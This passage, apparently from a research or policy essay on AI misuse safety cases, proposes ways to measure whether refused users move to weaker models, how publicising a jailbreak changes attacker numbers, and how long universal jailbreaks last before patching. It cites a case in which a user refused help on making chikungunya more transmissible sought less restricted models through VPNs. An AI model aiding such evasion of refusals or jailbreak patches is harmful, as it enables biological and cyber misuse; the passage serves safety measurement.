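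To find out whether weaker models replace stronger ones, researchers would have to track what people do after a refusal. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which a user was refused help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, then used VPNs to reach less restricted models. One case can't show how common this is. Companies could estimate how many people moved to another service by comparing records of the accounts they had banned. Capability tests on the same tasks would then show whether those people got equivalent help there.

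The effect of publishing a jailbreak on the number of attackers is easier to measure. A developer could count the accounts making prohibited requests in the weeks before and after a jailbreak appears on a public forum, excluding researchers who are testing it. If many more new accounts appeared and went on to seek further harmful help, persistence would matter more for cybercrime, and the safety case would need to assume that the number of attempts grows with publicity. If the same accounts switched to the new jailbreak, the fixed number of attempts would be a reasonable approximation.

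Developers could also publish how long each universal jailbreak worked, from its first known use to the patch, with separate figures for public and private ones. If the private ones typically lasted two months, a novice who found or bought one could finish a 60-day project with it.
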